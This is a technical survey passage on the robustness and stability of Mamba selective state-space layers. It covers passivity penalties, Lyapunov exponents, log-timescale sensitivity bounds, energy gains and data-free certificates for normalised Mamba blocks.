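$$\begin{pmatrix} F^\top P F - P + 2\beta I & F^\top (PG - C^\top) \\ (PG - C^\top)^\top F & G^\top P G - CG - (CG)^\top - 2D \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

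The largest positive eigenvalue of this matrix measures the violation. Since it is differentiable, Zubić and Scaramuzza average it over the tokens in each training batch and add it to the loss with a small weight.

They tested the penalty on SST, a forecasting model that combines a Mamba branch for long-range patterns with an attention branch for short-range ones. Four of the seven datasets cover electricity transformers, and the others cover weather, electricity use and traffic. The model predicts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 readings from the previous 672. The table gives averages over all 28 pairs of dataset and horizon.

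| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean violation | 0.0358 | 0.0029 |
| Largest eigenvalue found | 2.60 | 1.90 |
| Mean squared error, clean data | 0.385804 | 0.385815 |

The mean violation fell by about 92 per cent, and fell in every pair. The error on clean data changed by less than 0.018 per cent in every run. Learning a diagonal $P$ instead of using the identity lowered the mean violation by only about another 0.2 per cent, and the learned entries stayed within 1 per cent of their starting value of 1.

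The penalty did not make the forecasts more robust. Zubić and Scaramuzza corrupted the test inputs in five ways, including random noise, isolated spikes and missing blocks. The penalised models had lower violations and slightly smaller states under every type of corruption, but their mean squared error was 0.70809, against 0.70808 without the penalty. Zubić and Scaramuzza suggest this is because the rest of the network absorbs much of the effect and the models were not trained on corrupted inputs. The Mamba branch also received only about 31 per cent of the weight in the combined forecast. A further penalty, meant to steer the model away from the Mamba branch when that branch's violation was high, had almost no effect.

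The penalty is based on passivity, which, unlike forgetting, depends on the sign of the output. The recurrence $h_{k+1} = 0.9\,h_k + u_k$ with output $h_{k+1}$ satisfies the matrix condition for $P = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. If the output is $-h_{k+1}$, the matrix's largest eigenvalue becomes 3.8, although the memory and the gain are the same. In the experiment, $P$ was the identity and $\beta$ was 0.001. With Mamba's usual diagonal transitions, the upper left block, which concerns forgetting, cannot have an eigenvalue above 0.002. Most of the original mean violation of 0.036 must therefore come from the terms that involve the input matrix and the readout. Mamba's state was already contracting before the penalty, and the 92 per cent reduction in the violation is little evidence that it now contracts faster.

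The experiment also provides no certificate, because the largest eigenvalue remained positive and the penalty covers only the tokens in the training data. Even if the inequality held for all those tokens, the result would apply only to the scan, since the inequality leaves out the normalisation, the skip connections and the weighting of the two branches.

### An exponent for long sequences

Halloran and colleagues measure forgetting by the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small gaps grow or shrink over an infinitely long sequence:

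$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\log\left\|\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\right\|.$$

A positive Lyapunov exponent means exponential growth. Halloran and colleagues prove that the exponent is never positive for a Mamba layer. The derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is the diagonal transition, so the logarithm of the product of these derivatives is a sum. For a single coordinate, the exponent is minus the decay rate times the long-run average of the timescale. Neither factor is negative, so the exponent cannot be positive.

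The exponent depends on the average timescale, whereas a uniform rate depends on the smallest. A layer with decay rate 1 that alternates between timescales of 0.1 and nearly 0 has an exponent of about $-0.05$, although it forgets almost nothing on half of its steps. But an exponent describes one input sequence in the limit of infinite length and gives no bound at a particular length. It can also be zero, as in the example where the timescale halves at every token and 37 per cent of the initial gap never fades.

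Halloran and colleagues state their theorem for small changes to both the state and the input. They wanted to know whether rounding errors build up when people fine-tune Mamba at reduced numerical precision. But their proof differentiates only with respect to the previous state. It fixes the timescale, input matrix and readout at the values computed from the original inputs, and changing a token alters all three.

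The conclusion largely holds when only one token changes. The later tokens are the same in both runs, so the gap between the states cannot grow after the changed token. But just after that token, the gap can be much larger than the change in the token, because the token also changes the transition.

Changes at every token, such as rounding errors, are more serious because each step adds a new gap to whatever remains of the old ones. In the recurrence $h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t$, whose exponent is exactly zero, an error of $\varepsilon$ at each of 10,000 steps can add up to $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$. The theorem rules out exponential growth but permits this accumulation.

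## How far a changed input can move a selective scan

In the recurrence $h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t$, small errors pile up because every step adds new input at full weight and forgets nothing. Mamba's exact update can't do both at once. Each number in its state follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1-a_t)\,c_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t},$$

so a step that keeps nearly all of the old state gives almost no weight to the new target. Humphries and Midgley call one such scalar recurrence a cell. They use the link between keeping and writing to bound the effect of a changed input at every length, without a floor on the timescale.

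### Three sources of error

Run one cell twice on different inputs and mark the second run with tildes. A changed token can change both the target and the timescale. Subtracting the two updates and rearranging gives the gap $e_t = h_t - \tilde h_t$ as

$$e_t = a_t e_{t-1} + (1-a_t)(c_t-\tilde c_t) + (a_t-\tilde a_t)(\tilde h_{t-1}-\tilde c_t).$$

The first term is the old error, which the transition shrinks. The second is the change in the target, multiplied by the weight the step gives its target. The third comes from the changed timescale and is proportional to the distance between the old state and the target, so changing the timescale has no effect if the state is already at its target.

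Suppose two runs are both at $-1$, with target 1 and decay rate 1. One takes a step with timescale 0.11 and the other with 0.10, so their transitions are 0.8958 and 0.9048. Because the state is 2 away from the target, a gap of 0.018 opens between the runs. The exponent of Halloran and colleagues tracks only the first of the three terms.

Suppose the second run's targets and starting state have size at most $M$, and let $\eta$ be the largest change of target at any step. As the previous section showed, the second run's state then also has size at most $M$, so $|\tilde h_{t-1}-\tilde c_t|$ is at most $2M$. Because a full Mamba block normalises its input, we can compute an $M$ that holds for every input.

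If both runs start from the same state, these facts already bound the gap by $2M+\eta$. But this bound stays near $2M$ however small the input change is, whereas a useful sensitivity bound has to shrink to zero with the change.

### What an additive bound costs

The obvious way to control the third term is to limit the difference between the timescales. If $|\Delta_t-\tilde\Delta_t|\le\eta_\Delta$ at every step, the transitions differ by at most $\lambda\eta_\Delta$, and the third term is at most $2M\lambda\eta_\Delta$. If nothing is known about how fast the cell forgets, the contributions of all the steps have to be added together. The changes of target don't add up in this way, since they enter through a weighted average and never contribute more than $\eta$. After $L$ steps from a common start, the bound is

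$$|e_L| \le \eta + 2M\lambda\eta_\Delta L.$$

The robustness theorem in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* has this form in Humphries and Midgley's restatement for one cell. With $\lambda=M=1$, $\eta=0$ and $\eta_\Delta=0.001$, the bound grows by 0.002 per step and reaches the trivial value of 2 after 1,000 steps.

The gap between two runs can actually grow with length, so the growth in the bound is not an artifact of the proof. For example, two runs can both start at 1 and have the target $-1$ at every step. If one uses the timescale $10^{-9}$ throughout and the other uses 0.001, the first hardly moves while the second drifts toward the target, and after 1,000 steps the gap is 1.26. So if we assume only that the timescales differ by at most 0.001, we cannot rule out a gap that grows with length until it nears $2M$.

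A floor stops the growth, because each contribution then decays by at least a fixed factor per step. With a floor $\Delta_{\text{lo}}$, the sum becomes a geometric series and the bound levels off at

$$\eta + \frac{2M\lambda\eta_\Delta}{e^{\lambda\Delta_{\text{lo}}}-1}.$$

When the floor $\Delta_{\text{lo}}$ is small, the second part is close to $2M\eta_\Delta/\Delta_{\text{lo}}$. In the numerical example, it is 0.199, 2.0 and 20 for floors of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The last value is ten times the trivial bound.

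Two other analyses from 2026 also depend on a floor. In *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) train a selective model on recorded outputs of many dynamical systems to predict the next output of an unseen system. Their robustness theorem bounds how much a change to the observed system's noise at one moment affects the prediction loss $n$ steps later. The bound is a constant times $n^5\max(\alpha, r)^n$, where $r$ is the rate at which the observed system forgets. They obtain $\alpha$, the selective layer's slowest transition, from a floor on the softplus timescale. The floor exists because they assume bounded noise, which keeps the observed outputs bounded.

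The factor $n^5$ outweighs the exponential decay for a long time when the floor is low. With decay rate 1, a floor of 0.01 and an observed system that forgets faster than the layer, $n^5\alpha^n$ peaks at about $2\times10^{11}$ after 500 steps and falls below 1 only after some 4,200. The theorem shows that the influence of one disturbance eventually dies out, as the generalisation argument requires, but it gives little information about the first few thousand steps.

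*Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (Piaseczny, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which many clients update a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. It gives a bound on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights that does not depend on sequence length. The bound assumes that every decay rate is at least $\gamma$ and every timescale at least $\delta$, so no transition exceeds $e^{-\gamma\delta}$. It contains the factor $1/(1-e^{-\gamma\delta})^2$, which is about 10,000 when $\gamma\delta=0.01$. In the paper's simulations of a single layer, no gradient exceeded the bound, and the clients' models disagreed more as $e^{-\gamma\delta}$ approached 1. The bound covers changes to the weights, so a better bound on changes to the input would not replace it.

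For a short, fixed horizon, the dependence on length may not matter. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses Mamba to predict a machine's response over the next ten steps and chooses the control inputs from the prediction. The paper sketches a Lipschitz bound by checking the network's operations one at a time and cites the known result that bounded inputs keep the state bounded. This can give a Lipschitz constant for ten steps, but a constant for all lengths requires showing how errors accumulate in the recurrence, which bounded states alone do not establish.

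### Measuring the timescale on a log scale

In the example where the gap reached 1.26, one timescale was a million times the other. A small change of input can't change the timescale that much in Mamba. The layer computes the timescale as $\Delta = \ln(1+e^z)$, where $z$ is a number called the pre-activation, and raising $\Delta$ from $10^{-9}$ to 0.001 requires raising $z$ from about $-20.7$ to $-6.9$. A change of 0.001 in $z$ near $-20.7$ alters the timescale by only about $10^{-12}$.

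Humphries and Midgley therefore measure the change as a ratio. They assume

$$|\log\Delta_t-\log\tilde\Delta_t| \le \rho \quad\text{at every step},$$

so the two timescales differ by at most a factor $e^\rho$. (Here $\rho$ is a size of perturbation, not a rate of contraction.) For softplus, the slope of $\log\Delta$ with respect to $z$ always lies between 0 and 1, so a bound on the change in $z$ is also a valid $\rho$, however small the timescale is.

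The central step is a lemma about one transition:

$$|a_t-\tilde a_t| \le (e^\rho-1)(1-a_t).$$

The change in the transition is at most a fixed fraction of the weight that the step gives to its target. To prove this, write $x=\lambda\Delta_t$ and let $s=\tilde\Delta_t/\Delta_t$ be the ratio of the timescales. The first run gives its target the weight $w(1)$ and the second gives it $w(s)$, where $w(s)=1-e^{-sx}$, so the transitions differ by exactly as much as these weights. As $s$ grows from zero, $w$ rises from zero ever less steeply. For $s\ge1$, its average slope between 1 and $s$ is therefore no more than its average slope between 0 and 1, which is $w(1)$. This gives

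$$w(s)-w(1) \le (s-1)\,w(1).$$

For $s<1$, the curve lies on or above the straight line from zero to $w(1)$, so $w(s)\ge s\,w(1)$ and

$$w(1)-w(s) \le (1-s)\,w(1).$$

Since $s$ lies between $e^{-\rho}$ and $e^\rho$, neither $s-1$ nor $1-s$ exceeds $e^\rho-1$. The weight $w(1)$ is $1-a_t$, which proves the lemma.

The two measures differ most when the cell is holding its state. At $\lambda\Delta=10^{-4}$, the weight on the target is about $10^{-4}$. Raising $\log\Delta$ by 0.1 moves the transition by about a tenth of that weight, while raising $\lambda\Delta$ by 0.01 moves it by 99.5 times that weight.

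The bound at every length now takes only a few lines. In the error identity, the second term is at most $(1-a_t)\eta$ and the lemma limits the third to $(1-a_t)\,2M(e^\rho-1)$. Therefore

$$|e_t| \le a_t|e_{t-1}| + (1-a_t)E, \qquad E = \eta+2M(e^\rho-1).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old gap and the constant $E$. If the old gap is at most $E$, the new one is too, and by induction

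$$|e_t| \le \max(|e_0|, E)$$

for every $t$, where $e_0$ is the initial gap. More precisely, if $P_t$ is the product of the first $t$ transitions, the gap is at most $P_t|e_0|+(1-P_t)E$.

The bound needs no floor on the timescales because each step scales its new disturbance by $1-a_t$, which is also the fraction of the old error it removes. A step with a tiny timescale therefore removes almost none of the old error and adds almost no new error. With $\rho=0.5$, $M=1$ and $\eta=0$, the bound is $2(e^{0.5}-1)\approx1.297$, below the trivial bound of 2. The theorem improves on the trivial bound only when $\rho<\log 2\approx0.69$, meaning the timescales differ by less than a factor of two. With $\rho=0.01$, the bound is 0.020 at any sequence length.

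A second derivation uses the continuous flow from the previous section. Step $t$ lasts for time $\Delta_t$ in one run and $\tilde\Delta_t$ in the other, so the two runs are on different clocks. The conference paper on the control-theoretic view treats this mismatch as an obstacle to a direct bound. Humphries and Midgley remove it by stretching each step of the second run to the length of the matching step in the first. On this common clock, the second run's speed toward its target is off by at most a factor of $e^\rho$, which creates a disturbance of at most $2M\lambda(e^\rho-1)$ per unit of time. Dividing by $\lambda$, the rate at which the flow removes error, again gives the bound $2M(e^\rho-1)$.

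The logarithmic bound improves on the additive one because $\rho$ comes directly from the pre-activation, without using the smallest possible timescale. If we know only the additive limit $\eta_\Delta$ and the floor $\Delta_{\text{lo}}$, we can still take $\rho=\log(1+\eta_\Delta/\Delta_{\text{lo}})$, but the result is about the same as the additive bound. In the earlier example with a floor of 0.01, the timescale part of $E$ is then 0.200, compared with 0.199 from the additive bound, or 0.201 from the slightly looser form in the control-theoretic paper.

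### How tight the cell bound is

To see how much of the bound is necessary, Humphries and Midgley construct two runs with a large gap between them. Both runs have the same target at each step, and it alternates between $M$ and $-M$. The first run's timescale is longer by a factor $Q=e^\rho$ when the target is $M$, and the second run's is longer by the same factor when the target is $-M$. The first run is therefore pulled harder toward $M$ and the second harder toward $-M$.

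Let $\tau$ be the smaller value of $\lambda\Delta$, and write $a=e^{-Q\tau}$ and $b=e^{-\tau}$. If $X$ is the first run's state after a step with target $M$, then two steps later it is

$$a\big(bX-(1-b)M\big)+(1-a)M = abX+M(1-2a+ab).$$

The second run follows the same formula with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Both sequences converge, and the difference of their limits is

$$2M\,\frac{b-a}{1-ab}.$$

As $\tau$ shrinks to zero this tends to

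$$2M\,\frac{Q-1}{Q+1} = 2M\tanh(\rho/2).$$

For $\rho=0.5$ and $M=1$, the first run settles near 0.245 and the second near $-0.245$, a gap of about 0.4898. Steps with $\tau=0.05$ already give a gap of 0.4895. Raising the first run's targets by $\eta$ adds $\eta$ to the gap, so the gap approaches $\eta+2M\tanh(\rho/2)$. Any bound that uses only $M$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ must be at least that large.

| Change $\rho$ in log timescale | Timescales differ by up to | Bound $E$ | Construction approaches | Ratio |
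|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.0201 | 0.0100 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.210 | 0.0999 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 1.297 | 0.490 | 2.65 |
| 0.6 | 82% | 1.644 | 0.583 | 2.82 |

The values in the table are for $M=1$ and $\eta=0$. The ratio is always $e^\rho+1$, so for small changes the theorem is loose by a factor of about 2. The proof allows the state to be $2M$ from its target at every step, but no run can stay that far away, because a state that starts at $-M$ with target $M$ moves toward the target. In the construction, the states stay near the middle, typically about $M$ from their targets.

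Humphries and Midgley also looked for worse cases numerically. They took a cell with $\lambda=M=1$, started both runs at zero, and used gradient ascent on the timescales and targets to maximise the final gap. The searches covered five values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.6 and lengths from 10 to 1,000 steps, starting from 64 random sequences and from sequences shaped like the construction. No gap exceeded $\eta+2M\tanh(\rho/2)$. At 300 steps or more, the searches from random sequences came within 0.4 per cent of this value and the shaped ones within 0.01 per cent. At ten steps the largest gap was already within 1.1 per cent.

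This suggests that the construction is the worst case and that a sharper proof could halve the bound for small changes. But a search can't rule out larger gaps, so Humphries and Midgley leave the question open. For $\eta>0$ the construction also places some of the first run's targets outside the range from $-M$ to $M$. If both runs' targets must stay in that range, a modified construction gives a gap approaching $\eta+(2M-\eta)\tanh(\rho/2)$, and the largest possible gap is again unknown.

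In a second search, with $\rho=0.01$ and $\eta=0$, the timescales came from pre-activations, as they do in a real layer. The search compared two ways of computing the timescale. For softplus, with pre-activations between $-48$ and 2, the floor is about $1.4\times10^{-21}$. The additive bound exceeds the log-scale bound from step 2 onward and the trivial bound from step 114 onward. At 3,000 steps it is more than 2,600 times the log-scale bound, and the floor makes no visible difference. The largest gap found levels off at about half of the log-scale bound, as in the first search.

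The other way of computing the timescale keeps it within a fixed range, here from 0.001 to 0.1, using $\Delta=\Delta_{\min}(\Delta_{\max}/\Delta_{\min})^{\sigma(z)}$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The additive bound is smaller than the log-scale bound for the first 38 steps, and the floor $\Delta_{\min}$ makes it level off at about 25.6 times the log-scale bound. If a cell's possible timescales span a narrow range, the additive bound with a floor can be the tighter of the two at every length. The log scale matters most when the timescale can become very small, as it can with softplus.

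### The update in the released code

As the previous section showed, the released Mamba code in effect enlarges the exact target $b_t=B_tu_t/\lambda$ to $\Psi(\lambda\Delta_t)\,b_t$, where $\Psi(x)=x/(1-e^{-x})$. A changed timescale therefore changes the target as well as how far the state moves.

Without an upper limit on the timescale, the second effect is unbounded. At $\lambda\Delta=1000$ the step erases the old state and sets the new one to $1000\,b_t$, so a 1 per cent change in the timescale moves the state by $10\,b_t$. Under the exact update the same change would have no noticeable effect, since the state would equal $b_t$ either way.

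With a ceiling $\Delta_{\text{hi}}$, the log-scale argument still works. A change of $\rho$ in $\log\Delta$ changes $\log\Psi$ by at most $\rho$, because the slope of one against the other lies between 0 and 1. Let $G=\Psi(\lambda\Delta_{\text{hi}})$ be the largest enlargement of the target. If $M$ bounds the size of $b_t$ in the second run and $\eta$ bounds its change, the effective targets differ by at most $G\eta+GM(e^\rho-1)$. Humphries and Midgley apply the cell theorem to these enlarged targets and obtain, for two runs that start at zero,

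$$|e_t| \le G\eta + 3GM(e^\rho-1)$$

at every length. The factor 3 replaces the 2 of the exact update because the timescale also alters the target.

For $\rho=0.01$, $M=1$ and $\eta=0$, the bound is 0.032 when $\lambda\Delta$ is at most 0.1, 0.048 when it is at most 1, and 0.30 when it is at most 10. For the exact update, the bound is 0.020 in all three cases. The first bound is largest for cells with large decay rates, since $G$ depends on the product of the decay rate and the ceiling on $\Delta$. No floor is necessary here either.

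### The worst step and the total energy

All of these bounds limit the gap at each step. Many certificates for recurrent networks limit the energy gain instead. For a selective cell without a floor, no finite bound on the energy gain holds at every sequence length.

A selective scan can exceed any proposed energy-norm gain if the sequence is long enough and the timescales are small enough. Consider two runs that start from a zero state, with the targets as the input and the state as the output. At the first step the timescale is large enough to overwrite the state, and the targets are 1 and 0.9, so the states differ by 0.1. After that the inputs agree and every step has $\lambda\Delta=10^{-9}$, so the gap stays close to 0.1 for millions of steps. In the worst-step norm, the ratio of output change to input change is 1 at every length. In the energy norm, the input change is 0.1 and the output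 change after $T$ steps is about $0.1\sqrt T$, so the ratio is about $\sqrt T$, which is 10 after 100 steps and 1,000 after a million.

The counterexample is ordinary behaviour for a selective layer. One token writes information into the state, the following tokens leave it there, and the readout continues to pass it to the output.

The selective cell's gain can exceed 1 because it can write fast and then forget slowly, so the energy of one change grows before the cell forgets it. Slow forgetting alone does not have this effect, since the earlier recurrence with fixed transition 0.99 and input weight 0.01 also forgets slowly, but its gain is 1 because it writes slowly too.

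A floor restores a finite energy gain. The lemma allows the last two terms of the error identity to be written together as $(1-a_t)d_t$, with

$$e_t = a_te_{t-1}+(1-a_t)d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le |c_t-\tilde c_t|+2M(e^{\rho_t}-1),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the change in $\log\Delta$ at step $t$. Let $\alpha=e^{-\lambda\Delta_{\text{lo}}}$ be the largest transition that the floor allows. Then, for runs with a common start,

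$$\sum_t e_t^2 \le \gamma^2\sum_t d_t^2, \qquad \gamma^2 = \frac{2-\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

The proof uses stored energy, as it did for fixed transitions. Let $V=p\,e^2$ with $p=\alpha/(2(1-\alpha))$, which makes $\gamma^2=p+1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$e_t^2 \le \Big(\frac{a_t^2}{p}+\frac{(1-a_t)^2}{\gamma^2}\Big)\big(p\,e_{t-1}^2+\gamma^2d_t^2\big).$$

The first bracket is a convex function of $a_t$, so on $[0,\alpha]$ it is largest at an endpoint, and it equals $1/(p+1)$ at both. Hence $(p+1)e_t^2\le p\,e_{t-1}^2+\gamma^2d_t^2$, and summing over all steps gives the result.

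For a small floor, $\gamma$ is close to $1/\sqrt{2\lambda\Delta_{\text{lo}}}$. It is about 7.1 when $\lambda\Delta_{\text{lo}}=0.01$ and about 71 when it is 0.0001. A scan that writes once at full weight and then holds at the floor comes close to these values, so the true gain also depends on the floor. At the softplus floor of $1.4\times10^{-21}$ from the numerical search, with decay rate 1, the gain is about $2\times10^{10}$. The stability argument for the robot controllers described earlier applies the small-gain theorem to energy gains, so it would not hold if a selective scan without a useful floor replaced their fixed recurrences.

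### Complex transitions and rounding

The cell theorem requires a diagonal state matrix and real transitions between 0 and 1. Mamba-3, a 2026 successor to Mamba, has a complex-valued state, and its transitions rotate the state as well as shrink it. For example, a transition of magnitude 0.99 that rotates the state by 0.1 radians removes 1 per cent of the old error, but the weight on the target, $|1-a|$, is about 0.1. The two weights then add up to more than 1, and targets that rotate in time with the state can drive it to about ten times their own size. Both the bound on the state and the induction on the gap therefore fail as written. Humphries and Midgley name the complex case as a next step.

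Rounding makes the bound depend on the floor again, even for real transitions. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer adds a small error at each step that is not multiplied by $1-a_t$. These errors can accumulate to as much as $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error of a single step, or about 1,000 times when $\lambda\Delta_{\text{lo}}=0.001$. In low precision the transition itself can round to 1, as 0.999 does in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. If the code computes the input term separately, as the released Mamba code does, the cell then adds its input without shrinking the previous state, and small changes can accumulate again as in $h_t=h_{t-1}+u_t$.

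## From one scan to a whole Mamba block

The cell theorem assumes limits on the size of the targets, how much they can change, and how much the logarithm of the timescale can change. In a Mamba block, the network computes the targets and the timescales from the tokens, so a certificate has to derive all three limits from the weights. This is impossible without normalisation, because large enough tokens can exceed any limit.

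### Products of the input with itself

The trouble does not depend on memory. Suppose the timescale is so large that every step overwrites the state. The state is then just the current target $B(u)u/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $B(u) = u$ it equals $u^2$, and a change $d$ in the token moves it by

$$(u+d)^2 - u^2 = 2ud + d^2.$$

An input change of $d = 0.01$ moves the state by 0.0201 when $u = 1$ and by about 20 when $u = 1000$. The ratio of output change to input change grows with the token, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

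Bounding the tokens restores a finite Lipschitz constant. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* proves the product rule that applies here: if $f$ and $g$ have Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_g$ and never exceed $M_f$ and $M_g$ in size, then their product has Lipschitz constant at most $M_f L_g + M_g L_f$.

A Mamba block multiplies functions of its input together several times. It first maps each token to a set of channels, each with its own scans. It then applies a short convolution, which mixes each channel with its values at the last few tokens, and the SiLU function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. The block computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from the result. It runs the scan, multiplies the state by $C$ to get the readout, and multiplies the readout by a gate, another function of the same token.

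### Counting the powers

Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, give a simple way to count these products. The growth exponent of a function $v$ is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\|v(x)\| \le c\,\|x\|^q + b$$

holds for all $x$ with some constants $c$ and $b$. A linear map has exponent 1, and so does SiLU. A bounded function such as the sigmoid has exponent 0. Composing two functions multiplies their exponents, adding them keeps the larger exponent, and multiplying them adds the exponents. Normalising before or after a function makes the exponent 0. These rules give upper bounds on growth, and the table applies them to a Mamba block without normalisation.

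| Quantity | Native block | Modified block |
|---|---|---|
| Scan input $u$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ | 1 | 0 |
| Transition | 0 | 0 |
| Input matrix $\Delta B$ | 2 | 0 |
| State | 3 | 1 |
| Readout | 4 | 1 |
| Output after the gate | 5 | 1 |

A block with a single channel and all weights equal to 1 shows where the fifth power comes from. For a large positive token $u$, softplus and SiLU both return about $u$. Starting from a zero state, the released update gives a state of about $u^3$. The readout is then about $u^4$ and the gated output about $u^5$, so doubling the token multiplies the output by about 32. With the exact input weight, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$, the timescale no longer contributes a factor of $u$, so the state, readout and gated output grow like $u^2$, $u^3$ and $u^4$ instead.

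Gu and colleagues prove that if the output actually grows like the $q$-th power of the input size along some direction, the steepest slope over inputs of size up to $R$ grows at least like $R^{q-1}$. No global Lipschitz constant therefore exists when $q > 1$. In the one-channel example, the slope is about $5u^4$.

Growth this fast also causes numerical overflow when blocks are stacked. If each block adds the fifth power of its input to that input, a value of 10 becomes about $10^5$ after one block and $10^{25}$ after two, and the third block's output exceeds the range of 32-bit arithmetic. Gu and colleagues trained forecasting models with three or eight Mamba blocks and no normalisation on data from electricity transformers and weather stations. Of 72 runs, 48 ended with a non-finite loss or a test error above $10^{12}$. The failure rate was 39 per cent with three blocks and 94 per cent with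 eight. When they rescaled the inputs to trained blocks and fitted the growth of the output, the largest exponent was 5.02.

The modified block computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from its input rescaled to unit length, and uses a sigmoid instead of SiLU in the gate. These changes reduce the exponent of the whole block to 1, and none of its 72 runs failed. Its forecasting error was lower than that of the normalised versions on the weather data and about the same on the transformer data.

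Linear growth bounds the size of the output, but it still does not provide the Lipschitz constant that a sensitivity certificate needs. The modified gate multiplies a readout $y$ by the sigmoid of a number $z$. Near $z = 0$, a change $d$ in $z$ moves the output by about $yd/4$. If the weights allow $y$ to reach 1,000 while $z$ stays near 0, the output moves by about $250d$, and larger inputs can move it further. The gated linear units in the L2RU benchmark models have the same problem.

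### What layer normalisation supplies

A full Mamba block begins with a layer normalisation. For each token it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a trained gain $\gamma_i$ and adds a trained offset $\beta_i$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta_i.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the coordinates and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The result lies in a bounded set that depends only on the gains and offsets, however large the token is. Humphries and Midgley start from this set to build a data-free certificate of the whole block.

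Before the gain and offset are applied, the rescaled coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_d$ sum to zero, and their squares sum to less than $d$. If one coordinate equals $z$, the others sum to $-z$, so their squares sum to at least $z^2/(d-1)$. Hence $z^2 + z^2/(d-1) < d$, which gives $|z| < \sqrt{d-1}$. At width 64, no coordinate can exceed 7.94 in absolute value.

The next operation is a linear map, and treating the coordinates separately there would waste much of this information. All 64 coordinates cannot be near 7.94 at once, because their squares would add up to far more than 64. Humphries and Midgley instead calculate the largest value of each weighted sum over the whole set. If $v$ is a row of the linear map with the gains multiplied in and $\bar v$ is the mean of its entries, the largest value is

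$$\sqrt{d}\;\|v - \bar v\mathbf 1\|_2,$$

apart from the contribution of the offsets. For a row of 64 entries, half of them 1 and half $-1$, this is 64. Taking each coordinate at its own limit gives 508. For a row whose entries are all equal, the true value is 0, since the coordinates add up to zero.

After the first linear map, Humphries and Midgley use interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number and computes the limits of each result from those of its inputs. They carry these intervals through the convolution, SiLU and the projections to get a range for every channel of $u$, every entry of $B$ and $C$, and the gate. The largest possible $|Bu|/\lambda$ is the limit $M$ on the targets. The range of the pre-activation $z$ gives a lower and an upper limit for the timescale.

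Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a very loose bound on the recurrence. Suppose the transition $a$ can lie anywhere from 0.9 to 0.999, and the old state $h$ and the target $c$ are at most 1 in size. The update $ah + (1-a)c$ is a weighted average, so it is also at most 1 in size. But interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of $a$ as separate numbers, so it combines the largest $a$ with the largest $1-a$ and returns $0.999 + 0.1 = 1.099$. Repeating the step raises the bound toward 100. On one of Humphries and Midgley's trained models, this made the bound on the state about 95 times larger than $M$. Treating $a$ as a single variable removes this looseness completely.

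Humphries and Midgley checked the bounds on normalised coordinates and on the state with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They proved the cell theorem by hand, and ordinary Python code calculates $M$ for a trained model.

### Following a change through the block

The certificate starts from two input sequences whose normalised tokens differ by at most $\delta$ in every coordinate at every position. It uses the ranges above to bound the change at each stage in turn. A hat marks the largest size of a quantity in its range, and $\ell$ marks a quantity's largest change per unit of $\delta$.

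1. **Scan input.** Each channel is a weighted sum of the token's coordinates, so it changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The convolution multiplies this limit by the sum of its absolute weights, and SiLU by its largest slope on the range. The result is $\ell_u\delta$.
2. **Projections.** The same rule for linear maps gives limits $\ell_B\delta$, $\ell_C\delta$ and $\ell_z\delta$ on the changes of $B$, $C$ and $z$. With softplus, the change in the logarithm of the timescale is at most $\rho = \ell_z\delta$.
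3. **Target.** The product rule gives $\eta = (\hat B\,\ell_u + \hat u\,\ell_B)\,\delta/\lambda$.
4. **State.** The cell theorem gives $E = \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1)$ at every sequence length.
5. **Readout.** Each channel adds up $C$ times the state over several state numbers. Every term changes by at most $\hat C E + M\ell_C\delta$, and a direct connection from $u$ to the output adds a little more.
6. **Gate.** If the readout is at most $\hat y$ in size and changes by at most $Y$, and the gate is at most $\hat s$ and changes by at most $\ell_g\delta$, the product changes by at most $\hat y\,\ell_g\delta + \hat s\,Y$.
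7. **Output.** The final projection adds up the channels, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The skip connection then adds the change in the block's raw input.

The certified slope, the limit on the change divided by $\delta$, grows quickly along this chain even when the starting values are modest. Suppose every $\ell$ in the list is 1, every hatted quantity except $\hat y$ is 2, and $\lambda = 1$, so that $M = 4$. The slope is then 4 for the target and $4 + 8 = 12$ for the state. With 16 state numbers per channel, the readout's slope is $16 \times (2 \times 12 + 4) = 448$. The readout itself can be as large as 128, so the slope after the gate is $128 + 2 \times 448 = 1{,}024$. If the output projection sums 128 channels with weights of size 0.1, the block's slope is about 13,000.

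If the hatted quantities are 4 instead of 2, the final slope rises twelvefold to about 157,000. The powers of the input that prevented a global bound remain, and normalisation only sets the size of the number being raised to a power.

### Two small models trained on order-book data

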